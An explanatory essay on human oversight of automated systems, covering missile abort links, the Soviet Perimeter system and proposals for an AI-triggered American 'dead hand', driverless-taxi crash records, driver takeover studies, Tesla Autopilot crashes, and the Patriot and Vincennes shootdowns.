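Allen and Levin think that even the final few seconds of flight could be enough to send an abort code. They cite satellite-navigation signals, which carry 50 bits per second, as an example of a sufficient data rate. At that rate, a 32-bit code takes 0.64 seconds and a more secure 128-bit code takes 2.6 seconds. The satellite could send the longer code once, perhaps twice, with no time to correct an error. In practice, the president would have to decide before re-entry.

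Their ideas for disposing of the missile are less developed than Frankel's. One is to redirect the rocket into outer space, but an ICBM reaches only about 7 km/s, and leaving the Earth takes about 11 km/s. Disarming the warhead is more practical, but the link they propose carries signals only to the missile, so the president wouldn't know whether the command had arrived. The Russians would still see a warhead falling towards them, and it would scatter radioactive material on impact even if it didn't explode.

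### Missiles that abort themselves

The US Navy has studied a system that would let a missile destroy itself without a human command, but only on test flights. The missile would compare its position with a programmed path and self-destruct if it crossed the boundary or broke another flight rule, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves*. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket already has a system of this kind.

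Speed is one reason to leave the person out of the decision. The Air Force calculated that a human decision adds 3.5 seconds, and a rocket flying at 2 km/s covers 7 km in that time. An automatic system can use those seconds to check whether the rocket corrects its course. General Wayne Monteith, who commanded the Air Force's launch range in Florida, also said that a person might make a mistake and software would not. That is true only if the software has the right rules and data. A submarine-launched missile can't receive satellite navigation signals until it leaves the water, and an enemy can jam or fake them.

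Proposals to let a warning signal alone abort an armed nuclear missile are hard to find. Frankel, Allen and Levin all leave the decision to people. The "passive" option from 1992 may have been a device that needed no command, but the name is too vague to be sure. Four kinds of signal could in principle trigger an automatic abort.

| Trigger | Mistake it could catch | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
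| The missile has no record of a valid launch order | A technical fault, or a crew firing without the codes | The fault that caused the launch also corrupts the record |
| The missile leaves its planned path | A guidance error | Fake navigation signals make a missile on the right path appear to be off course |
| The warning sensors stop reporting an attack | A launch on a false alarm | An enemy blinds or hacks the sensors during a real attack |
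| No enemy warhead has exploded when the first ones should have landed | A launch on a false alarm | The attack cuts the links to the detectors, or the warheads arrive late |

The flight-path check that the Navy studied would not catch a president's mistake, because a missile fired on a false alarm still follows its planned path. An automatic abort for that case would need information about the reported attack that prompted the launch.

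The best evidence of a false alarm would be the absence of explosions. War on the Rocks argues that the United States can be sure of a nuclear attack only when its sensors detect an actual detonation. Suppose Russia appears to launch ICBMs at minute 0 and US missiles leave at minute 20. The Russian warheads should explode around minute 30, and the US missiles should land around minute 50. If nothing has exploded by minute 35, the alarm was probably false, and an abort signal has about 14 minutes to reach the US missiles before plasma blocks it.

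Missiles in flight can't detect explosions in the country that launched them, so a system on the ground or in orbit has to signal them. Designers must also decide what the missiles do if no signal arrives. If they continue, a broken link lets a mistaken strike go ahead. If they abort, they work like bombers under positive control, and an enemy who destroys the transmitters also stops the retaliation. A person could try to find out why no signal had arrived, but an automatic rule would respond the same way every time, so an enemy who learned the rule could plan an attack around it.

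### Reliability

Military officers also worry that an abort mechanism would make the missiles less dependable. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they were very uncomfortable with destruct links, mainly because of the added complexity. They disliked PALs even more, because these locks can stop a captain from firing, while a destruct link takes effect only after launch. Frankel hoped this preference would make his system a substitute for locks on naval weapons, but missile submarines have since gained coded controls, which weakens his argument.

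Random receiver failures would matter little. If they destroyed one missile in a thousand, a force of 400 would lose 0.4 missiles on average, compared with 40 lost to ordinary failures at a rate of 10%. A flaw common to every receiver is much more dangerous because it could destroy all 400 missiles at once. Test flights can measure random failures, but they may not reveal a shared flaw that appears only under an enemy's attack.

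### Leaders who launch because they can change their minds

A president might take more risks with missiles that could be stopped after launch. Frankel calls this playing "chicken" and replies that it is hardly realistic, given forty years of nuclear history. The reply is weak, because leaders in those years had no missiles they could stop.

Presidents could recall bombers, and at least one used them to apply pressure. In October 1969 Richard Nixon secretly sent nuclear-armed B-52s on patrols over Alaska, hoping that Soviet leaders would notice and press North Vietnam to make concessions. A bomber can circle for hours while diplomats talk, but a missile fired as a bluff would leave them less than half an hour. The case suggests that leaders use a force more freely when they can recall it, though it doesn't show that Nixon would have fired missiles in the same way.

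### Launch on warning with a way back

Frankel expected his system to make launch on warning more credible. An enemy may doubt that a president would fire within a few minutes on sensor reports alone, and so may attack anyway. Frankel argued that a president who could destroy the missiles after launch would have about twenty more minutes to weigh the evidence, which would make the threat to launch some of the ICBMs easier to believe. President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning had a related aim. The National Security Archive describes it as ruling out reliance on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while keeping Soviet planners uncertain about what the United States would do.

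The extra evidence would address only some of the objections to launching early. William Odom, an Army officer on President Carter's White House staff, argued in 1979 that the warning systems weren't good enough to show whether the ICBMs were under attack. An abort option would allow more time to find out. But Odom also thought that the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos and that their explosions could destroy later US missiles arriving in the same area, and an abort would solve neither problem. Launch under attack is still an option for the Minuteman III, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*.

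The deterrent gain may also be small. War on the Rocks reports simulations in which about 100 to 200 of the 400 US silo missiles survived a Russian attack, even when no Russian weapons malfunctioned. Submarines would carry about 1,000 more warheads. An enemy who expects that much retaliation has little reason to care whether the silos are empty.

The other country's reaction is harder to control. Russian satellites could detect US missiles within a minute or so of launch. In the earlier example, the US missiles leave at minute 20 and the president aborts them at minute 35, so Russian leaders would have watched them approach for about 14 minutes. If Russia also launches on warning, it could fire before the abort. Frankel proposes that the United States notify Moscow at once, which might convince Russian leaders if only one stray missile were coming. If they saw 400, they would have to trust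 a US promise that the president could still destroy the missiles and intended to.

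## The case for machines that act with no human in the decision

An abort link is useful only if a president given more time will decide better. Some engineers and strategists start from cases where no design can give the person enough time. A driver who can't react before the crash, or a president who can't assess an attack before the warheads land, adds delay and a chance of error. Keeping that person in the decision can make things worse, because designers may rely on a human correction that never comes. They conclude that designers should remove the person and make the machine good enough to work alone. Their argument depends on whether the machine is good enough, and on how anyone could find out.

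### How a driverless taxi handles trouble

Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. They operate at SAE Level 4, where the automation does all the driving under certain conditions and nobody has to supervise it. When something fails, a Level 3 car can prompt its driver to take over, but a Level 4 car has to reach a safe state by itself because the only person on board may be asleep in the back seat.

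The car therefore has backups for the parts it needs to stop. Waymo's taxis have a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails, along with backup steering, braking and power. The software chooses how to stop based on the fault. The car can pull over at the next suitable place if the fault is minor, but may have to stop in its lane if it is serious. Stopping in the lane protects the passenger from a failing car but leaves an obstacle in the road.

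A passenger in a driverless car has roughly the same powers as one in an ordinary taxi. The passenger can change the destination, call a support agent or press a button to request that the car pull over. The button works as a command abort, although the car chooses where to stop. The passenger can't steer, brake or tell the car to go through a gap it has rejected.

Waymo's remote staff can advise its cars but don't drive them. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work on Waymo's safety research, describe the service as having no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely". When the software can't interpret a scene, such as a lane half closed by cones, the car sends camera images and a question to an employee. The employee can answer or suggest a path, but the car keeps control and can reject the suggestion. The person supplies information and the machine decides, which is the reverse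 of a warning-only system. This arrangement also avoids steering over a mobile network, where a quarter-second delay would let a car at 50 km/h travel 3.5 metres before it responded.

Remote assistance can fail when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many sent requests to remote staff for confirmation. The requests piled up, and cars waited at junctions and blocked traffic until the company suspended the service.

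Pulling over to stop can also be the wrong response. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to reach a safe state and dragged her about six metres. Most human drivers would have known that she might be under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

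### The crash record

Waymo publishes the newest comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had. These figures include every such crash, whoever was at fault.

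| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle only | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell the least and make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. These totals don't separate crashes in which another driver hit the taxi from behind, which a car can do little about, from those in which the taxi hit the vehicle ahead.

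Waymo built the human baseline from police reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. It also adjusted the human injury rate upward to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would still be 74%.

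The baseline averages everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking, so it doesn't show how the taxis compare with a sober, attentive driver in a new car. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. The count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the taxi, such as two other cars colliding while avoiding a taxi that had stopped in an awkward place.

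An earlier version of the analysis passed peer review as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), but it too came from Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is a more independent check. The insurers' institute reviewed the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and found 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. It judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. They had 81% fewer injury crashes.

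The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for its mileage, and they couldn't calculate rates for its competitors, which don't publish theirs. The strong record is therefore one company's, and is weak evidence about driverless cars in general.

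### Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter network came closer to full automation than any other nuclear system. Its command missiles could broadcast a launch order to surviving ICBMs. Soviet leaders feared a decapitating strike, which would kill them or cut their communications before they could retaliate. US presidents had dealt with the same danger by giving some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch, according to Blair (2014). Soviet leaders refused to delegate that authority because their political system kept control at the top, so they dug deep command bunkers and automated part of the response.

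*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) and *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) differ in detail but agree on the main steps.

1. In a crisis, the leaders issue a preliminary command. It connects the circuits that carry launch orders, which can't work in peacetime, and authorises a reserve command post to act if certain conditions are met.
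2. Sensors that measure light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether it can still reach the General Staff, the military's central command. By some accounts it waits between 15 minutes and an hour for an order to stop.
4. If contact is lost and no such order arrives, authority passes to duty officers in a bunker, who can fire the command missiles.

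Requiring several kinds of signal helps prevent natural events from being mistaken for an attack, since lightning produces light but no radiation. But a single warhead exploding by accident could set off all four kinds of sensor. Only the check on communications would distinguish that accident from an attack that had destroyed the government.

Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the last step needed a person. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in a 1992 interview that the system was in place and that nobody had to push a button (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). Viktor Surikov, who designed the automatic trigger with his staff, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that it "was never realized" because Marshal Akhromeyev had rejected the design on Korobushin's advice.

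Blair, who interviewed Russian scientists involved in the project, also described a system whose sensors would fire the command missiles automatically. The Independent's report on his findings mentions a test in November 1984, when the Soviet Union launched a communications rocket and then, 40 minutes later, an SS-18 missile by remote control. The test suggests that a rocket could relay a launch order, but it doesn't show whether a person or a machine would have launched the rocket.

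The best evidence suggests that the final step involved a person. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which they would have announced to the enemy when switching it on. The idea lacked support among the leaders, and the system never operated that way. Documents from the period deserve more weight than memories from years later. Korobushin may also have meant that the silo crews had no button to push, which would be true because the command missiles bypassed them. Podvig adds that it is still unknown how much discretion the officers at the reserve post had.

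The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, which seems to defeat the purpose of a deterrent. Former Soviet officers explained that the system was meant to influence their own leaders, according to Horowitz and his co-authors. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if an attack destroyed Moscow. Partial automation would then make a launch on a false alarm less likely. This may be the strongest argument for partial automation in any nuclear force, but it holds only if the system waits for real explosions.

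### A proposal for an American system

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two US deterrence specialists, argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need to go further. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might give only six minutes of warning, far less than an ICBM. Stealthy cruise missiles could arrive with even less warning and destroy command centres before the main attack. The president might be dead, cut off or still trying to understand the reports when the time to respond ran out. They argued that an enemy who was no longer certain of retaliation might attack.

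Under the proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, select the approved response and send the order. Supporters could say the president still makes the decision, with far more time to think than in a crisis. But the president can't decide in advance how to respond to a situation nobody foresaw, such as the research rocket that alarmed Russian officers in 1995.

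The proposal also differs from Perimeter in its trigger. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, while the American system would launch on warning, without the president, based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported five US missiles. A system that acted on the satellite data might have launched, while one like Perimeter would have done nothing because no warhead had exploded.

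Lowther and McGiffin offered automation as one of four options. The United States could instead build forces better able to survive a first strike, attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to, or place its own missiles close enough to Russia and China to give them the same short warning. They saw serious drawbacks in all of these, and wrote that they cared less about which option the country chose than about its failure to deal with the shrinking time to respond.

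### Replies to the proposal

In *Whither Skynet?*, Luke O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputes the premise that newer missiles leave the president less time to respond. He points out that a hypersonic glide vehicle, which rides up on a missile and then glides to its target, takes longer than an ordinary ICBM over a long route. Defenders would have more trouble predicting where it would land, but the president would have more time to order a response. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but O'Brien notes that the Soviet Union could have used them in the Cold War.

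A more basic problem is the lack of real attacks to learn from. Software can learn what a missile launch looks like from hundreds of test flights, but no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that designers would have to rely entirely on simulated data (Field 2019, *Strangelove redux*). Simulations contain only the attacks and false alarms that their creators thought of. Lowther and McGiffin concede part of this, contrasting nuclear war with the board game Go, which a computer mastered by playing it repeatedly.

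O'Brien adds that a Go program always sees the whole board, whereas in a crisis the enemy would feed false data to some sensors and destroy others. AI has become far more capable since 2019, which weakens his doubts that a computer could cope with ambiguous information. But there would still be no record of real attacks to check a more capable program's judgement against.

Poor data have already misled one government. In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, ran a computer model called VRYAN that compared US and Soviet strength and was supposed to warn when a pre-emptive strike became necessary. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green write that intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched their leaders' fears. The model's results then reinforced those fears. VRYAN's output was only advisory, so people still had a chance to doubt it.

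An automatic launch would remove that chance, and nobody could reverse it without an abort link. Real attacks are also so rare that even a very accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms.

Submarines hidden at sea reduce the need to launch quickly. Horowitz argues that a country with forces like these can do without a few minutes of warning because it can retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting a first strike and the deaths of many Americans. But launching automatically wouldn't stop the incoming warheads either. It would save those lives only if the threat of an automatic launch deterred the attack, and the submarines already provide a similar threat.

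Their concern about the president's survival is harder to dismiss, because someone must order submarines to fire. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts and an Air Force One that can refuel in the air. He also mentions sealed instructions for submarine captains, like the letters that British prime ministers write in case the government is destroyed. All these measures leave the final decision to a person who can consider what has happened.

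### Why a vulnerable state might still automate

These replies are strongest for a country with many submarines at sea. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that the more a state fears losing its ability to retaliate, the more likely it is to accept risky automation. Every nuclear force must always be ready to fire on a valid order and must never fire without one, and measures that improve one of these can weaken the other. A state confident it could retaliate can give priority to preventing a mistaken launch, while one that expects to lose its missiles in the first half hour may worry more about failing to launch at all.

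Fear of a first strike could push a state such as China towards letting a computer launch missiles, even after an official promise to keep people in control. US officials worried most about a warning system that reported an attack when there was none, while Chinese officials worried more about one that missed a real attack. China was investing in AI to help its forces recognise and respond to a disarming strike, though that is still far from letting a computer launch missiles.

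A government could have other reasons to automate. One that feared a coup might trust software, and the few people who controlled it, more than its generals. Another might hope to deter a stronger enemy by announcing that any attack would set off a response nobody could stop. The three researchers compare this to tearing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. That works only if the other driver sees it, and a state can't easily show an enemy what its software will do, so it would take on the danger of automatic launch without much of the deterrent value.

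### What testing can show

Waymo's taxis have had 3 serious-injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would be expected to have 58. Allowing for chance, the true average for the taxis over that distance is below 8, with 95% confidence. The Cruise accident shows that the software can still fail in rare situations, but engineers can study such a failure and correct it before the cars drive many more miles.

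A government could partly imitate this by running an automatic response system for years without connecting it to any missiles, and counting how often it would have fired. Forty years without a false launch would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below 3 ÷ 40 a year, or about one every 13 years. Most of those years would be peaceful, so the result would be weak evidence of how the system would behave in a crisis, which is when a government would switch it on. Without a real nuclear attack, the trial also couldn't show whether the system would recognise one.

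## Whether people correct the machine in time

A human override works only if a person notices the machine's error, understands it and acts before it does harm. If the person manages each step 90% of the time, and the chances are independent, the override succeeds only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The steps also share one deadline, so a driver who is slow to notice the error has less time to understand it and act.

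### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the best-known explanation of why people make poor backups for machines. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where computers ran normal operations and people took over when something went wrong.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, usually including emergencies, to the operator. Automation also takes away the practice the operator needs to handle emergencies, because manual skill fades without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice during a fault that calls for more skill than usual.

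The operator also loses track of the process. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over at once has to act on very little information.

Experiments published in 1950 found that even highly motivated people can't stay effective for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Checking a computer's decisions is harder still, because the computer makes them faster than a person can and uses more data. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. Bainbridge argues that if designers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, they have given the human monitor "an impossible task".

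In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

Bainbridge thought that people should not always have final control. Manual shutdown can work if the operator has several minutes to understand what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

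### Omission and commission

Kahn and colleagues define two main forms of automation bias. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as the airline crews did when they relied on a take-off alarm that never sounded. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, such as a driver who follows a navigation system the wrong way up a one-way street.

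In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid and some without. In one set of events that the aid failed to mention, students with the aid responded correctly to only 59%, compared with 97% for students without it. Many also followed the aid when it gave bad advice, even though they knew that the other instruments, which contradicted it, were always right. The experiment shows that people can do worse with a mostly reliable aid than with none, although professional crews have more training and more to lose than students.

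### What drivers notice and understand

The British Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviews 59 studies of SAE Level 2 systems, which control speed and steering while the driver supervises. Drivers generally paid less attention with these systems on than when they drove themselves. In one simulator experiment, drivers got worse during the drive at telling dangerously stopped vehicles from safely stopped ones, and they got worse faster with the system on. In a 20-month study on real roads, drivers who were used to the system were almost twice as likely to do something else, such as use a phone, while it was on.

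The findings are mixed. Tesla owners in one American study kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time with Autopilot on, though a driver can look at the road without thinking about it. Measurements of mental workload also varied, but most studies found little or no difference from ordinary driving.

The evidence on whether people understand these systems is more worrying. In a survey of more than 700 people, only 9% knew that Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. In another study, only 10% of participants understood both what a car's driving modes did and who was responsible in each. Drivers in Australia sometimes thought the car was still steering when it had returned control to them. Two studies found that owners of cars with these systems knew no more about the systems than other people.

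Many of the studies were small, and only one took place in Britain. Most involved short drives in controlled settings, often with a researcher present. Drivers probably behave better when someone is watching, so the studies may underestimate how much attention drifts on a long commute.

### How long drivers take to resume control

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, the car drove itself until an alert sounded or a hazard appeared, and researchers measured how many seconds the driver took to brake, steer or press a button. Nearly all the experiments used simulators.

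Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from the car, but the averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a phone or tablet added about 1.3 seconds, and drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent. They were also about a second faster the second time they had to take over, so experiments that repeat the test may make drivers look quicker than they would be on the road, where a real emergency may be their first.

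Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a motorway simulator under no time pressure. The drivers either monitored the car or read a newspaper, and took back control when the car prompted them. They took about 4.5 seconds on average when monitoring and 6 seconds when reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The longest time shows how slowly a driver may respond to a routine request, though the same driver might have been much quicker in an emergency.

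The slowest drivers matter more than the average because a car that gives everyone the same time will fail them first. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment they cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for data with a long tail, then

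- a limit of 4.33 seconds is too short for 42% of them
- a limit of 7 seconds is too short for 8%
- a limit that suits 99% of them must be about 10.3 seconds.

At 110 km/h, a car travels 314 metres in 10.3 seconds. Its sensors would have to detect the problem from that far away, or the car would have to slow down while it waited.

Giving every driver a very long warning can also cause problems. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm, and that with longer warnings the quality of the takeover stops improving and can get worse. They suggest that the car should estimate how long its driver will need and add a margin. This adds another possible source of error, because the car must assess the driver's state correctly.

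A driver who has taken control may still be in danger. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. In 2,031 of the analysed cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. The time to collision then fell below its earlier minimum in 78.5% of these cases. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

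Part of that fall follows from how time to collision is calculated and does not mean that the drivers responded badly. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the car ahead holds its speed, braking at 1.7 m/s² is enough to avoid hitting it, but the time to collision starts to rise at once only if the driver brakes harder than 10² / 30 = 3.3 m/s². A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² will therefore avoid the crash even though the time to collision keeps falling at first. The data also leave out drivers who never took over, whom an override can't protect.

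### Tesla Autopilot

Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, has the longest public record of drivers expected to correct a machine. It combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, and the driver must supervise it at all times. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, wrote in an email after testing it that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Weeks later, in the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky. The driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

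NHTSA later reviewed nearly a thousand crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. Ten seconds is far longer than most people in the takeover experiments needed, so these drivers probably did not notice the hazard, or expected the car to deal with it, rather than reacting too slowly.

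In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and updated their software over the air. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when the driver switched on automatic steering, and could suspend use of the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues point out that the recall included no training and that drivers could ignore some of the changes.

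NHTSA opened a new investigation in April 2024 to find out whether the recall had worked, after about 20 crashes in updated cars. Judging whether the update helped would also require knowing how far those cars had driven. In October 2025 the agency began investigating reports that Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system had run red lights and entered the wrong lane. It planned to examine whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond.

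Inattentive drivers remain a problem. In September 2026, a member of Congress asked NHTSA to act on misuse of both systems (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). The next month, Lambert reported on a crash that killed a man on Route 55 (*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, 2026). Tesla's data show that driver assistance was on, but that alone doesn't establish whether the driver tried to steer back.

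A driver's override can make things worse. In Florida in 2019, a driver using Autopilot had his foot on the accelerator while he reached for a phone he had dropped. The pressure overrode the cruise control, and the car went through a junction and killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle. The driver later testified that he had expected the car to brake. In 2025 a jury put a third of the blame on Tesla. Another jury had cleared the company in 2023 over a different fatal crash.

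In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter (Global News, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home*).

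### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets set conditions unless an operator stops it.

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and showed it heading towards the battery. The crew received no valid coded radio reply, which would have identified the aircraft as friendly. British investigators thought the Tornado's equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked some of the codes and had no direct link to headquarters, which might have known about the aircraft. The crew had about one minute to decide.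 They trusted the classification and fired, killing both men on board.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

On April 2, a Patriot battery tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of military software accidents, explains that several Patriot radars close together could create such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently without realising that the system was in automatic mode and would fire as soon as they were ready. The battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. Nobody had to approve the shot, and the crew had almost no time to stop it once the launchers were ready.

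These three incidents made up a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. In both shootdowns, the harm came from trusting the machine. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made an error of commission, but it is hard to say what they should have checked instead. Their other evidence was the lack of a radio reply from the plane, which was consistent with the computer's mistake.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

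The USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a Navy combat system that tracks aircraft and can fire automatically. On July 3, 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus A300 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack. They fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

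Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but members of the crew reported that it was descending. One operator also reported a military identification code, which he had probably picked up from an aircraft still on the ground.

The crew had more ways to check than the Patriot battery did. They could have read the altitude again, and they did consult a timetable of airline flights and call the aircraft by radio. A sailor missed the flight in the timetable, partly because it had left late. The airliner's pilots did not answer the radio warnings, perhaps because they didn't realise the warnings were meant for them. The ship was in a gun battle at the time, and about four minutes passed between when the aircraft appeared on radar and the decision to fire.

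Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of bias against automation, because the crew acted against correct data from the machine. That fits the result, but there is little sign that anyone saw the altitude and chose not to believe it. The display may have misled them. By one reconstruction that Ding reports, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. A crew member who asked about 4474 would then have heard that it was descending, which was true of the Navy aircraft.

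The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had already concluded that the aircraft was no threat. He did not challenge the Vincennes, and later wrote that he had assumed its crew had better information. His trust in the more advanced ship may have removed the last chance to save the airliner. Excessive trust and a failure to use good data could both have contributed to the shootdown.

### How the Army and the Navy ran similar systems

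Kahn and colleagues compare the two services because Patriot and Aegis have similar automatic functions.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal practice | Automatic engagement is the default in 2002 guidance | Sailors make more of the decisions themselves |
| Identifying aircraft | Crews tended to accept the computer's classification | Several qualified sailors take part |
| Training | Repetitive drills for a fast response | Crews learn that identification equipment can fail |

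The Army made its choice because a ballistic missile leaves so little time that a crew who stopped to check each one might not fire at all. The mistake was to bring the same habits to a war in which Patriot's radars mostly detected friendly aircraft. Requiring an operator's approval did not guarantee a real check. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved the wrong target.

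The comparison gives limited support to the Navy's approach, since the approach did not prevent the deadliest of these accidents. Some of the evidence for it also comes from a 1991 training manual, written three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so part of the caution may be a response to that accident.

### Ding's explanation

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks investigators focus too much on what operators did in the last few minutes, even though engineers and procurement officials had made many of the important decisions years earlier.

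The Pentagon usually bought software by a "waterfall" process. Officials and contractors first agreed on a list of requirements, and the contractor then designed, built and tested the software. Its users tried it near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because displays are hard to use, weaknesses stay hidden, and known faults cost too much to fix.

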